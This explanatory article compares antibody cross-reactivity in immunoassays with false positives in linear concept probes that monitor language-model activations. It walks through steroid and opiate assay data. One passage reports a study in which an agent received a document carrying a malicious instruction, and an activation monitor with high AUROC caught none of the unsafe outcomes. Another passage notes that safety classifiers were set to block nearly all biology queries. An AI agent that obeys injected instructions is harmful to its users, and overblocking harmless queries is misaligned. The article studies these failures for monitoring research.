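# Cross-reactivity in immunoassays and false positives in AI concept probes: can a probe's specificity be certified?

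## What are immunoassays and concept probes?

An immunoassay is a laboratory test that uses antibodies to detect or measure one substance in a sample, such as a hormone in blood or a drug in urine. A concept probe is a small classifier that takes the internal activity of an AI language model as input and returns a score for one concept, such as deception. Both can respond to something other than their target. An antibody sometimes binds a molecule that resembles the intended one, which chemists call cross-reactivity, and a probe sometimes gives a high score to text that contains only a related concept. Assay makers routinely test for cross-reactivity and print the results for their customers. It is an open question whether probe makers could do the same, and what a clean result would prove. No published work appears to develop this comparison, so it is an argument to test rather than an established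 method.

### How an immunoassay works

Antibodies are immune system proteins that each bind tightly to a particular three-dimensional shape, called an epitope, on the surface of another molecule. The substance the laboratory wants to measure is the analyte. Ideally the epitope occurs only on the analyte, but *Pitfalls in the lab assessment of hypopituitarism* (Schilbach and Bidlingmaier, 2024) points out that hormones come in families with very similar structures. In one of its examples, a test for luteinising hormone, which the pituitary gland releases, can give a false positive in pregnancy because the antibody also binds the pregnancy hormone hCG. In that test hCG is a cross-reactant, a substance other than the analyte that the assay's antibody also binds.

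For a large molecule, the designer can require two different antibodies to bind at different epitopes before any signal appears. Drugs and other small molecules cannot bind two antibodies at once, so designers often use a competitive assay. *Immunoassay Methods and their Applications in Pharmaceutical Analysis* describes one common version. The manufacturer coats a surface with a limited amount of antibody and supplies a copy of the analyte labelled with a tag that an instrument can measure. The technician adds the patient's sample and a fixed dose of the labelled copy. The analyte in the sample and the labelled copy compete for the same few binding sites. The technician then washes away whatever did not bind and measures the label that remains. The more analyte the sample contains, the fewer sites the labelled copy occupies, and the lower the signal.

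Some idealised numbers make the relation concrete. Suppose there are 100 binding sites and 1,000 labelled molecules, and the antibody binds labelled and unlabelled analyte equally well. With A molecules of analyte in the sample, labelled molecules occupy a share 1,000 / (1,000 + A) of the sites. If A is zero, the label sits on all 100 sites. If A is 1,000, it sits on 50, and if A is 9,000, on 10. (Real laboratories read the concentration off a calibration curve, which they draw from samples of known strength.)

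Users often want a yes or no rather than a concentration. The laboratory then chooses a cutoff, a value that separates negative from positive results. The World Organisation for Animal Health's *Glossary of terms* (2023) allows for an indeterminate zone around the cutoff. In a competitive assay, a signal below the cutoff counts as positive. On a competitive drug-test strip, for instance, a missing coloured line means that the drug is present. *Lateral Flow Immunoassays for Detecting Viral Infectious Antigens and Antibodies* notes that this can make such strips hard to interpret.

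Suppose the cutoff in the example is 50 labelled sites and a sample gives a reading of 40. 1,500 molecules of analyte would produce that reading, but so would enough of some cross-reactant, since it also keeps labelled molecules off the antibody.

### How a concept probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of processing blocks, 30 or fewer in some models and 80 or more in others. For each token, each block produces a list of typically several thousand numbers. These lists are the model's activations. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) describe them as the model's internal representation of the text up to that point. They and many other researchers work from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction in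 the space of possible activations. The activations for text with more of the concept should then lie further along that direction.

A linear probe measures how far along it lies. The builder first merges the activations of all the tokens in a text into one vector h, for example by averaging them or by keeping only the last token's. The probe's score is

s = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

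where d is the number of activations, w holds one weight for each of them, and b is a constant. If s exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe's output counts as positive.

The weights come from labelled examples, some with the target concept (the one the builder wants to detect) and some without it. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) describes several ways to compute them. A very simple one is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives w. Any difference between the two groups ends up in w, even if it is unrelated to the concept, so careful builders match their examples. *Retrieval is Enough* (2026) recommends pairs of sentences that are identical except for the word that carries the concept. For gender, one such pair is "The doctor said she would call back" and the same sentence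 with "he". No single word carries a concept like deception, so matching is much harder.

Other builders use an optimiser to adjust w and b until the scores match the labels as closely as possible. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes this way at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a comparable system for Claude models, in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger set of classifiers. Probes are attractive because the model already computes its activations, so a probe adds only a little arithmetic.

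### A probe in two dimensions

Suppose a builder wants a probe for scam emails in a model whose activations consist of just two numbers, h₁, which rises with fraud, and h₂, which rises with sales language. Real models don't have such convenient coordinates. The builder has four training emails: two scams at (3, 2) and (5, 2), and two ordinary messages at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). The scams average (4, 2) and the ordinary messages average (0, 0). The difference is (4, 2), which the builder can halve to w = (2, 1) without changing how the probe ranks emails. Setting b = −5 puts a score of zero halfway between the two averages, so zero is a natural threshold.

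Two new emails then arrive. One is a scam that asks for a password in a few plain words. The other is an honest but very pushy newsletter from a shop.

| Email | h₁ (fraud) | h₂ (sales language) | Score 2h₁ + h₂ − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training scam | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Training scam | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Ordinary message | −1 | 1 | −6 |
| Ordinary message | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Plain-worded scam | 3 | 0 | 1 |
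| Shop newsletter | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The newsletter contains no more fraud than one of the ordinary messages, yet it scores above zero. Both training scams happened to use sales language, so the recipe put weight on h₂ as well as h₁. Sales language is a related concept here, meaning one that is distinct from the target but tends to occur with it. The newsletter also scores exactly the same as the plain-worded scam, because both lie on the line 2h₁ + h₂ = 6, where every point scores 1. In a model with 4,096 activations, the points that share a given score fill a space of 4,095 dimensions, so a huge variety of texts could in principle produce that score.

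### Error rates and AUROC

Sensitivity is the share of actual positives that a test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it flags. On the six emails, with the threshold at zero, the probe flags all three scams and one of the three honest emails, the newsletter, so its sensitivity is 100% and its false positive rate is 33%. Raising the threshold to 2 clears the newsletter but misses the plain-worded scam, and no threshold catches that scam without also flagging the newsletter.

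Since both rates move with the threshold, researchers often report a measure that does not depend on it. AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half. In symbols, which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, also uses:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

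Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The six emails form nine pairs, each with one scam and one honest message. The probe ranks eight pairs correctly and ties on the ninth, so its AUROC is 8.5/9, or about 0.94. Adding another 97 ordinary messages, all with scores below zero, raises the AUROC to 299.5/300, or above 0.998, but the probe still flags the newsletter.

A probe's AUROC therefore depends heavily on the choice of negative examples. Hazenoot and colleagues, for instance, probed four models for environmental, social and governance topics in business text. Their linear probes reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on environmental sentences and 0.91 on governance. A quarter of the sentences for each topic came from a keyword search, which can turn up sentences where "green" describes a traffic light. Such sentences make the test somewhat harder than random text would,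 but a keyword list covers only the confusions its compiler thought of.

A high AUROC also does not guarantee a usable threshold. Gao monitored a small language model acting as an agent, just after it had received a document containing a malicious instruction, and tried to predict from its activations whether it would follow the instruction. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but with a threshold fixed in advance to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent did something unsafe. Gao had required at least 40 such cases and so treats the evidence as insufficient, but the two missing cases are unlikely to explain the failure to detect any of the 38.

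### Two meanings of specificity

Laboratory scientists use "specificity" for two properties, and the difference matters for probes too. Analytical specificity is the degree to which a test responds only to its target. Diagnostic specificity is the share of truly negative cases in a given population that test negative, which equals one minus the false positive rate.

A test can have excellent diagnostic specificity and poor analytical specificity at the same time, provided that the cross-reactant is rare. Let c be the share of true negatives who carry the cross-reactant, f the false positive rate among them, and e the false positive rate among everyone else. Then

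diagnostic specificity = 1 − [c·f + (1 − c)·e]

A test that comes out positive whenever the cross-reactant is present (f = 1) and makes no other false positives (e = 0) has a diagnostic specificity of 99% where 1% of people carry the cross-reactant. The same test has a specificity of only 40% where 60% carry it.

Tests for past Zika infection show how far this can go. Antibodies against dengue, a closely related virus, can bind the Zika protein in the test. (The roles are reversed here, since the patient's antibody is the analyte and the kit supplies the protein it binds.) In *Serodiagnosis of Zika virus (ZIKV) infections by a novel NS1-based ELISA*, a Zika test reached 99.8% specificity in 1,015 healthy people from Germany, the United States, Argentina and Zimbabwe. *Diagnostic performance of commercial IgM and IgG enzyme-linked immunoassays* reports a specificity of 27.3% for a commercial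 Zika test in patients recovering from confirmed dengue, with 40 of the 55 samples that gave a clear result testing positive. The kits may differ, which could explain part of the gap. But results varied just as widely among the dengue patients, who were all tested with one kit. The test was correctly negative for 12 of 13 samples from patients with a first dengue infection, but for only 3 of 42 from patients who had had dengue before.

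According to WOAH's *Validation of diagnostic assays for infectious diseases of terrestrial animals* (2023), a laboratory cannot replace the population study by testing the kit against a list of likely cross-reactants. No such list covers every cross-reacting substance in a population, or the variation from one sample to the next, so WOAH requires separate evidence for each kind of specificity.

Most published figures for AI safety classifiers measure diagnostic specificity. Anthropic's probe-based system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a diagnostic specificity of 99.95% for the system as a whole. That is good for the average user, but the refusal rate can be very different for the small group whose harmless questions lie close to the forbidden topic. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it deliberately set the safety classifiers to block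 almost all biology queries, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains, and later narrowed them. (Anthropic does not specify whether those classifiers are probes.) Users who never asked about biology would have had no reason to notice. Kramár and colleagues measure false positives separately on "hard negatives", harmless prompts that closely resemble attacks. Such false positives are a serious concern in cybersecurity, where a request to defend a system can look very much like a request to break into one.

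A false positive rate, even on hard negatives, measures how often the probe wrongly flags a text, not what in the text raised the score. In the toy example, we can see from h₁ and h₂ that sales language raised the newsletter's score. But a real probe combines thousands of unnamed activations, and the operator receives only s, so the operator can't tell from a high score alone whether the target concept caused it.

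## Why do antibodies bind the wrong molecule?

An immunoassay reading, like a probe's score, doesn't show what caused it. But chemists know a lot about which molecules can distort a reading and by how much, and the explanation starts with how an antibody binds its target.

### Binding by shape and charge

A molecule stays in an antibody's binding site if the two surfaces fit closely enough for several weak forces to add up. Opposite charges attract, hydrogen bonds form, and oily patches cling together because the surrounding water excludes them. These forces mostly act over very short distances, so a badly fitting molecule loses most of them. Proteopedia's *1jgl*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of molecular structures, describes an antibody that holds the sex hormone estradiol in a deep, water-repelling pocket.

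Antibodies can distinguish molecules that have the same basic skeleton but different charges. The dye malachite green, for example, carries a positive charge, while the "leuco" form that animals convert it into does not. *Theoretical Calculation and Experimental Verification Demonstrated the Impossibility of Finding Haptens* compared the binding of two such dyes and their metabolites with the charge differences between them. It concluded that no single molecule could be used to raise antibodies that bind both forms.

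How well an antibody fits a molecule depends only on the surfaces that touch. Any molecule with the same epitope can bind, however different the rest of it is and whatever it does in the body. A molecule with a slightly different epitope can bind too. The mismatch removes some of the weak forces holding it in place, so it falls off sooner, but it may still stay long enough to stop a labelled copy of the target from binding.

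For example, cortisol, a stress hormone from the adrenal glands, and prednisolone, an anti-inflammatory drug, differ only by one extra double bond in prednisolone, according to *Gut Bacterial 20-Hydroxysteroid Dehydrogenases Modify Endogenous Glucocorticoids and Corticosteroid Drugs*. In *Structural insight to elucidate the binding specificity of the anti-cortisol Fab fragment*, Eronen, Tullila and colleagues (2023) isolated antibodies that bind cortisol tightly and studied how they bind related steroids. One of the resulting X-ray structures, RCSB PDB's *Crystal Structure of Anti-cortisol Fab in Complex with Prednisolone*, shows the drug in the cortisol binding site. The site is also flexible. According to Proteopedia's summary of the work, two of its side chains can change position, probably before the steroid arrives.

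### More molecules than antibodies

One might hope to avoid the problem by finding an antibody that fits one molecule and nothing else. A counting argument by Petrella (2025), in *Antibodies and cryptographic hash functions*, suggests that the average antibody is nowhere near this. One person has somewhere between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰ distinct antibodies. To estimate the number of possible protein epitopes, Petrella imagines a patch of 15 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Each can be any of 20 types and can sit at any of five depths, which gives

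(20 × 5)¹⁵ = 10³⁰ epitopes.

This estimate is deliberately low, since it ignores larger patches and every molecule that isn't a protein. If each epitope binds one antibody on average, then even in a person with 10¹⁰ antibodies, each antibody must bind about 10²⁰ different epitopes. This calculation assumes that the immune system can respond to almost anything, but even if only one epitope in a hundred binds an antibody, each antibody must still bind about 10¹⁸ epitopes.

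Antibodies can still be useful in a laboratory because 10²⁰ is a tiny fraction of 10³⁰. Petrella estimates the chance that a randomly chosen epitope binds a given antibody at between one in 10⁷ and one in 10¹². He compares this to the hash functions that computers use to fingerprint files. A vast number of files share each fingerprint, but two files picked at random will practically never share one.

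Petrella also estimates how many of the body's own molecules a newly made antibody should bind. He assumes there are 10,000 such molecules with up to 1,000 epitopes each. If each epitope again binds one antibody on average, the antibody should bind between 0.001 and 1 of them, which he finds consistent with experiments that test antibodies against large collections of human proteins.

The reassuring odds apply to random epitopes, though, which rarely occur in an assay. Petrella expects chance-level binding only where two epitopes differ "more than slightly", and prednisolone differs only very slightly from cortisol. His model also treats binding as all-or-nothing, but some molecules bind a thousand times more weakly than others. Chemists therefore have to measure how strongly each molecule similar to the analyte binds.

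### Two ways to measure cross-reactivity

The usual measure for competitive assays compares how much of each substance it takes to halve the signal. Chemists call this concentration the IC50, and define

cross-reactivity = IC50(analyte) / IC50(cross-reactant) × 100%.

In the example with 100 binding sites and 1,000 labelled molecules, 1,000 molecules of analyte pushed the label off half the sites. A cross-reactant that binds a tenth as tightly would need roughly 10,000 molecules to do the same, so its cross-reactivity is about 10%. A reading of 40 labelled sites could therefore come from 1,500 molecules of analyte or roughly 15,000 molecules of this cross-reactant.

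*Broad Cross-Reactivity of a Microcystin ELISA Confirmed Using 19 Quantitative Reference Materials* applies the formula to toxins from blue-green algae. The reference toxin, microcystin-LR, halved the signal at 287 picograms per millilitre, and the related toxin microcystin-RY halved it at 184. Microcystin-RY's cross-reactivity is therefore 287/184, or 156%. A figure above 100% means that the assay responds more strongly to the cross-reactant than to the substance it was designed to detect. This can happen because the way an animal makes antibodies does not guarantee that the intended molecule will fit them best.

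Cross-reactivity also depends on the units used. Nodularin-R, another toxin in the same test, has a cross-reactivity of 116% by weight but 97% by number of molecules, because its molecules are lighter than those of microcystin-LR.

The second measure is closer to what happens in a patient's sample. The chemist "spikes" a sample, meaning that they add a known amount of the cross-reactant, and sees how far the reading rises:

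cross-reactivity = apparent analyte / substance added × 100%.

The apparent analyte is a sample's reading with the spike minus its reading without the spike. In *Multicenter performance evaluation of a second generation cortisol assay*, Vogeser, Kratzsch and colleagues (2017) used this method on an older Roche cortisol assay. They added 100 nanograms per millilitre (ng/mL) of prednisolone to human serum and reported a cross-reactivity of 171%, which means the cortisol reading rose by 171 ng/mL.

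### Why one antibody can give several figures

The percentage depends on how the assay is run as well as on the antibody. Sotnikov, Zherdev and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Changing Cross-Reactivity for Different Immunoassays Using the Same Antibodies*. They tested antibodies against sulfonamides, a family of antibiotics, and measured cross-reactivity relative to one member, sulfachlorpyridazine. In one assay format, another member, sulfadimethoxine, had a cross-reactivity of 2%. When they used five times as much antibody and labelled copy in the same format, the figure rose to 19%.

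The IC50 of sulfadimethoxine, the cross-reactant, hardly changed, going from 121 to 120 micrograms per millilitre, while that of sulfachlorpyridazine, the reference substance, rose from 2.6 to 23. The comparison therefore changed because the assay had become almost nine times less sensitive to the reference substance, not because it had become more sensitive to the cross-reactant.

Cross-reactivity also depends on how long the sample and antibody are in contact. In a test for the antibiotic clinafloxacin, Sotnikov and colleagues measured 22% cross-reactivity for a related drug, enrofloxacin, after seven minutes of contact and only 2% after an hour. Presumably binding hasn't reached equilibrium after seven minutes, so tight binders haven't yet displaced weak ones.

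The effect of the amounts is easier to see with a little algebra. When binding sites are plentiful, almost every molecule finds a free one, so a weak binder takes up nearly as many sites as a tight binder. When sites are scarce, the tight binder gets most of them. Becskereki, Horvai and Tóth (2021), in *The Selectivity of Immunoassays and of Biomimetic Binding Assays with Imprinted Polymers*, derived an exact formula for an assay with one kind of binding site. If the labelled copy binds as tightly as the analyte, their formula simplifies to

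cross-reactivity = 100% / [B + (1 − B)·r]

where B is the fraction of the labelled copy that sits on the antibody and r is the number of times more tightly the analyte binds than the cross-reactant. For r = 10, the percentages are as follows.

| Fraction of label on the antibody (B) | Cross-reactivity |
|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 13% |
| Close to 0 | 10% |

At the top of the table, the assay can't distinguish the two molecules at all, even though one binds ten times more tightly than the other. As more analyte or cross-reactant enters the sample, B falls and the assay becomes more selective.

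This is why Becskereki and colleagues call the IC50 ratio "only a rough estimate". It is a single number, but the quantity it is meant to represent changes with the contents of the sample. Many assays start with about half of the label bound to the antibody, so halving the signal brings B to 0.25, and the chemist in this example would report 13%. In use, the true figure would range from 18% down to 10%. That error is tolerable for many purposes, and Becskereki and colleagues accept the ratio as a reasonable approximation for a well-designed assay with one kind of site.

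The problem can be much worse with two kinds of binding site. Becskereki and colleagues simulated a material with a few strong sites that prefer the analyte ten to one, and ten times as many weak sites with no preference. As analyte was added, selectivity rose at first, then fell once the strong sites had filled up. The IC50 ratio happened to match the peak selectivity, so it overstated the material's selectivity at almost every other amount of analyte. The simulated material was a synthetic substitute for antibodies, but many assays use polyclonal antibodies, which are a mixture from many different immune cells and also have more than one kind of site.

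Becskereki and colleagues quote the immunoassay pioneer Roger Ekins, who made the same criticism in 1991, warning that the IC50 ratio "may substantially misrepresent" the error that a cross-reactant causes. They recommend spiking samples at several analyte concentrations instead. This requires no theory of how the binding works, and it takes no more measurements than the IC50 method because the chemist doesn't have to plot a separate curve for the cross-reactant.

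However, a measurement at a single spike concentration isn't conclusive. Vogeser and colleagues measured 171% for prednisolone with a spike of 100 ng/mL, while an earlier study of Roche's older cortisol assay reported 148% with 1,000 ng/mL. For a related drug, 6-methylprednisolone, the two figures are 389% and 249%. Different laboratories and samples may explain part of the gap. The one-site formula doesn't explain it, because it predicts a higher percentage at the larger dose for a molecule that binds more tightly than the analyte. Roche's older assay used polyclonal antibodies, so several kinds of binding site may be involved.

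### Krasowski and colleagues' study of steroid assays

The earlier study, *Cross-reactivity of steroid hormone immunoassays* (Krasowski, Drees and colleagues, 2014), examined five Roche assays for cortisol, estradiol, progesterone, testosterone and DHEA sulfate (an adrenal hormone). Steroids are hard for antibodies to tell apart because they all share a skeleton of four carbon rings and differ only in what is attached to it.

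Krasowski and colleagues spiked normal human plasma with natural steroids and steroid drugs and compared each sample with unspiked plasma. They classed cross-reactivity as strong at 5% or more, weak at 0.5 to 4.9%, and absent below 0.05%. For some compounds they relied on the figures in Roche's package inserts.

Seven compounds cross-reacted strongly in the testosterone assay, six in the cortisol assay, one in the progesterone assay, and none in the estradiol or DHEA sulfate assays. These counts are only roughly comparable, because the dose ranged from 100 ng/mL in the testosterone assay to 50,000 ng/mL in the DHEA sulfate assay, and percentage cross-reactivity can change with the dose.

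They also asked whether software could have predicted the results from the molecules' structures. The software lists the chemical features of two molecules and divides the number they share by the number that occur in either, giving a score from 0 (no shared features) to 1 (identical lists). Every strong cross-reactant and most of the weak ones scored at least 0.8 against the assay's target.

A high score did not guarantee cross-reactivity, though. In the testosterone assay, 20 of the 59 compounds with no cross-reactivity scored 0.8 or more. In the cortisol assay, most of the strong cross-reactants scored 0.867 or higher, but so did tetrahydrocortisone, which had no measurable effect. The method compares flat diagrams of molecules, so it can't distinguish two that differ only in how their atoms are arranged in space, though an antibody often can.

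More elaborate models don't necessarily solve this problem. *Experimental Study and Molecular Modeling of Antibody Interactions with Different Fluoroquinolones* tested one antibody on 26 related antibiotics and found that docking, which simulates how each molecule sits in the binding site, did not distinguish the cross-reactants from the rest.

So similarity is useful for deciding what to test first, but it can't replace the test. The study also provides little evidence about accidental binding by unrelated molecules, because almost everything on the list was a steroid.

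### Harm depends on percentage and concentration

High cross-reactivity is harmless if the cross-reactant is never in the sample. Some manufacturers illicitly add the steroid dexamethasone to face masks. *The application of a lateral flow immunographic assay to rapidly test* for dexamethasone describes an antibody with 124.5% cross-reactivity for prednisolone. The developers weren't worried, because inspectors had never found prednisolone in Chinese cosmetics. Their argument is sound as long as manufacturers don't start using prednisolone instead.

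The converse also holds: *Analytical Methods for the Determination of Neuroactive Steroids* warns that even a weak cross-reactant can inflate a result if there is more of it than of the analyte. As a first approximation,

reading = true analyte + (cross-reactivity / 100) × concentration of cross-reactant,

with one such term for each cross-reactant in the sample. Krasowski and colleagues searched the literature for the concentrations that each compound reaches in human blood and estimated the false signal in this way. The table below multiplies their cortisol percentages by the highest concentrations they list. For comparison, they give a normal morning cortisol level as 62 to 194 ng/mL.

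| Compound and who has it | Cross-reactivity | Highest concentration (ng/mL) | False cortisol (ng/mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-Methylprednisolone, patients on the drug | 249% | 1,000 | 2,490 |
| Prednisolone, child transplant patients | 148% | 400 | 592 |
| 21-Deoxycortisol, healthy children | 45.4% | 0.43 | 0.2 |
| 21-Deoxycortisol, 21-hydroxylase deficiency | 45.4% | 140 | 64 |
| Fludrocortisone, after a single dose | 7.7% | 0.36 | 0.03 |
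| 11-Deoxycortisol, after the drug metyrapone | 4.6% | 250 | 11.5 |
| 17-Hydroxyprogesterone, 21-hydroxylase deficiency | 1.6% | 1,005 | 16 |

Prednisolone alone can produce a cortisol reading about three times the upper limit of normal in a patient with no cortisol. Long treatment with such drugs can shut down the patient's own cortisol production, and a doctor who measures cortisol to check for that would be falsely reassured.

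The two rows for 21-deoxycortisol have the same antibody, molecule and percentage, but the false signal differs by a factor of more than 300. People with 21-hydroxylase deficiency lack a working version of an enzyme needed to make cortisol, so its chemical precursors and their by-products build up in the blood. A false signal of 64 ng/mL is just inside the normal morning range. The assay is therefore least reliable in people whose cortisol production has failed, who are among those doctors most want to test.

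Ranking the compounds by percentage cross-reactivity would also misjudge which ones add the most false cortisol. Fludrocortisone counts as a strong cross-reactant at 7.7% and 17-hydroxyprogesterone as a weak one at 1.6%, but 17-hydroxyprogesterone can add more than 500 times as much false cortisol. If a patient had the highest reported levels of both 21-deoxycortisol and 17-hydroxyprogesterone, they would together add about 80 ng/mL of false cortisol.

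How much a false signal matters depends on the normal level of the analyte. 17-hydroxyprogesterone has a cross-reactivity of only 1.2% in the progesterone assay, but at 1,005 ng/mL it adds 12 ng/mL of false progesterone, and the upper limit of normal for men is 1.4 ng/mL. Norethindrone, a hormone in some contraceptive pills, has a cross-reactivity of 6.7% in the testosterone assay and reaches 20 ng/mL in the blood. This adds about 1.3 ng/mL of false testosterone, which would be a modest error for men, whose normal range extends to 10 ng/mL, but is more than twice the upper limit of 0.5 ng/mL for women.

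These are worst-case estimates. Krasowski and colleagues measured most of the cortisol percentages at 1,000 ng/mL and then applied them to concentrations that were often far lower, where the true percentage may be different. They couldn't estimate the harm from two other strong cross-reactants, 6β-hydroxycortisol (158%) and allotetrahydrocortisol (165%), because they found no published blood concentrations for either.

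Roche later replaced the polyclonal antibodies in its cortisol assay with a monoclonal one, in which every antibody molecule is the same. In Vogeser and colleagues' tests, this change cut cross-reactivity from 171% to 8% for prednisolone and from 389% to 12% for 6-methylprednisolone, but raised it from 0.3% to 6.6% for cortisone, a natural steroid. The new antibody has a different binding site, so a different set of molecules nearly fit it, and a manufacturer that changes antibodies has to retest every compound.

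Roche reports 2.4% cross-reactivity with 21-deoxycortisol in the newer assay, which would reduce the false signal at 140 ng/mL from 64 to about 3 ng/mL. The company still warns of falsely high readings in patients on prednisolone. At 8% cross-reactivity, 400 ng/mL of the drug would add about 32 ng/mL, roughly half the lowest normal morning level.

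## What do assay makers test and publish?

Laboratories learn about an assay's cross-reactants mainly from the package insert, the technical leaflet that comes with the kit. It includes a table of the substances the maker has tested and how strongly the assay responded to each. A probe maker who wanted to publish something similar would start from these tables, so it matters how assay makers compile them and what they leave out.

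Laboratories can't easily check such tables themselves. McEnroe, Dimeski and colleagues (2018), in *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry*, note that routine quality control does not readily reveal errors from interferents, which are substances that distort a reading and include cross-reactants. A control sample of known strength will expose a faulty instrument, but it doesn't contain the drugs a particular patient is taking. McEnroe and colleagues therefore want manufacturers to look for interferents while designing the assay.

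### Testing one substance at a time

Assay makers' standard guideline for interference testing is EP07, published by the Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI). The third edition, from April 2018, is still current. According to CLSI's page for *Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* (2018), the institute reaffirmed the text unchanged in October 2022 and added a step-by-step guide in March 2026. The next review should come around October 2027, since CLSI generally waits five years after reaffirming a document.

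An assay maker first lists substances that might cross-react. Makers of drug tests typically choose common prescription and over-the-counter medicines, especially those that people are likely to take with the target drug (Krasowski, Pizon and colleagues, 2009, *Using molecular similarity to highlight the challenges*).

The maker then chooses a concentration for each substance, high enough that a clean result covers nearly all patients but not so high that no patient could reach it. EP37, CLSI's *Supplemental Tables for Interference Testing in Clinical Chemistry* (2025), is a companion to EP07 that recommends test concentrations. It used to be a set of printed tables and is now a searchable database, with references for the levels that drugs reach in treatment. CLSI does not present it as a complete list or require makers to test everything on it.

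The next step is the experiment, which CLSI calls paired-difference testing. A technician adds the test substance to one portion of a sample, as in the cortisol studies, and the same volume of plain solvent to another, so that both are equally diluted. Any difference between their results larger than the measurement noise must then come from the added substance.

Noise determines how many times the technician has to repeat the measurement. If repeated readings of one sample have a standard deviation s, and the maker wants to detect a difference of d, a standard statistical formula gives the number of readings needed for each portion:

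n = 2 × [(1.96 + 1.645) × s / d]²

This gives a 95% chance of detecting a true difference of size d, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. Thermo Fisher's April 2020 *DRI Opiate Assay* insert lists a standard deviation of about 8 ng/mL for readings near the lower cutoff. With that standard deviation, detecting a shift of 30 ng/mL would take two readings of each portion, and detecting a shift of 15 ng/mL would take eight.

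If the difference is larger than a limit the maker set in advance, the maker repeats the experiment at several concentrations to see how the effect grows. EP07 also has a chapter on checking the result in real patients by comparing those whose samples contain the substance with those whose samples don't. Finally, the maker tells customers what it found.

### What the insert contains

Drug screens need a slightly different design because they give a yes-or-no result. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the company Immunalysis tested an opiate urine assay before the agency cleared it for sale in the US. The assay's lower cutoff is 300 ng/mL of morphine.

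Immunalysis tested 16 chemical relatives of morphine in drug-free urine. For each one, it looked for the concentration that gives the same result as 300 ng/mL of morphine. Cross-reactivity is 300 divided by that concentration, as a percentage. Codeine gave the same result at 200 ng/mL, so its cross-reactivity is 150%.

For about 75 unrelated drugs, Immunalysis instead added a large fixed amount, usually 100,000 ng/mL, to urine that already contained morphine. The sample with 225 ng/mL of morphine, 25% below the 300 ng/mL cutoff, had to stay negative, and the sample with 375 ng/mL had to stay positive. Starting just below the cutoff makes the test more sensitive, because a drug only has to add 75 ng/mL of apparent morphine to turn the first sample positive. At 100,000 ng/mL, any cross-reactivity above 0.075% should therefore show up, whereas in drug-free urine it would have to exceed 0.3%.

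The second sample is for detecting substances that lower the reading. None of the unrelated drugs changed either result, but boric acid turned the 375 ng/mL sample negative, so it could hide a real positive.

The table below compares some of Immunalysis's entries with those for Thermo Fisher's assay, which has the same cutoff. Thermo Fisher publishes only the concentrations, but the percentages can be calculated from them.

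| Compound | Immunalysis: ng/mL equivalent to cutoff | Cross-reactivity | DRI: ng/mL equivalent to cutoff | Cross-reactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6-Acetylmorphine (from heroin) | 150 | 200% | 280 | 107% |
| Codeine | 200 | 150% | 180 | 167% |
| Hydrocodone | 400 | 75% | 650 | 46% |
| Hydromorphone | 700 | 43% | 1,400 | 21% |
| Oxycodone | 10,000 | 3.0% | 10,500 | 2.9% |
| Oxymorphone | 20,000 | 1.5% | 37,000 | 0.8% |
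| Naloxone | 60,000 | 0.5% | Negative at 100,000 | Below 0.3% |
| Ranitidine | No effect at 100,000 | Below about 0.075% | 500,000 | 0.06% |

The last row shows that a report of no effect does not rule out cross-reactivity. Thermo Fisher found that ranitidine, a stomach medicine with no obvious connection to opiates, triggers the DRI assay at 500,000 ng/mL. Immunalysis found no effect at 100,000 ng/mL. But if its assay had the same 0.06% cross-reactivity, that concentration would add only 60 ng/mL of apparent morphine, and the 225 ng/mL sample would read 285 and stay negative. The two results are therefore compatible with identical antibodies.

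Every negative entry sets only an upper limit on cross-reactivity, and some of these limits are high. Thermo Fisher lists thebaine, a natural component of opium, as negative at 1,100 ng/mL. If the test used drug-free urine, the result rules out only cross-reactivity above about 27%.

Some makers don't publish enough data to calculate a percentage. The *Cross Reactivity* sheet for another opiate test, the Synchron OP 300, lists one concentration for each compound and whether the result was positive or negative. Oxycodone is positive at 25,000 ng/mL, which shows only that its cross-reactivity is at least 1.2%.

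The percentages also depend on the cutoff. Immunalysis sells the same assay with a higher cutoff of 2,000 ng/mL, at which heroin's cross-reactivity falls from 100% to 50% and dihydrocodeine's rises from 200% to 333%.

Thermo Fisher's insert also includes a comparison on real urine samples, which comes closer to measuring diagnostic specificity. The DRI assay flagged seven of the 88 samples that a more specific chemical method classed as negative at the lower cutoff, which gives a specificity of 92%. Thermo Fisher does not report what was in those seven samples.

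### Wanted cross-reactivity

In a cortisol assay, any cross-reaction is an error. But drug screens often target a whole class of drugs, so their makers want some cross-reactivity. Krasowski, Pizon and colleagues found that every opiate immunoassay on the US market used antibodies raised only against morphine. An emergency doctor also wants to know about heroin, codeine and hydrocodone, and the assay can detect them only because the morphine antibody binds them too.

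This works well for drugs that closely resemble morphine, such as codeine, which scores 0.943 against morphine on the 0-to-1 scale of shared chemical features. Oxycodone scores 0.800, and many assays barely respond to it. Of the eight that Krasowski and colleagues compared in 2009, two essentially could not detect oxycodone, and three more turned positive only at 16,000 ng/mL or higher. They estimated that only three of seven assays would readily detect oxycodone in a person taking 20 mg a day. Oxycodone was then the 17th most prescribed drug in the United States.

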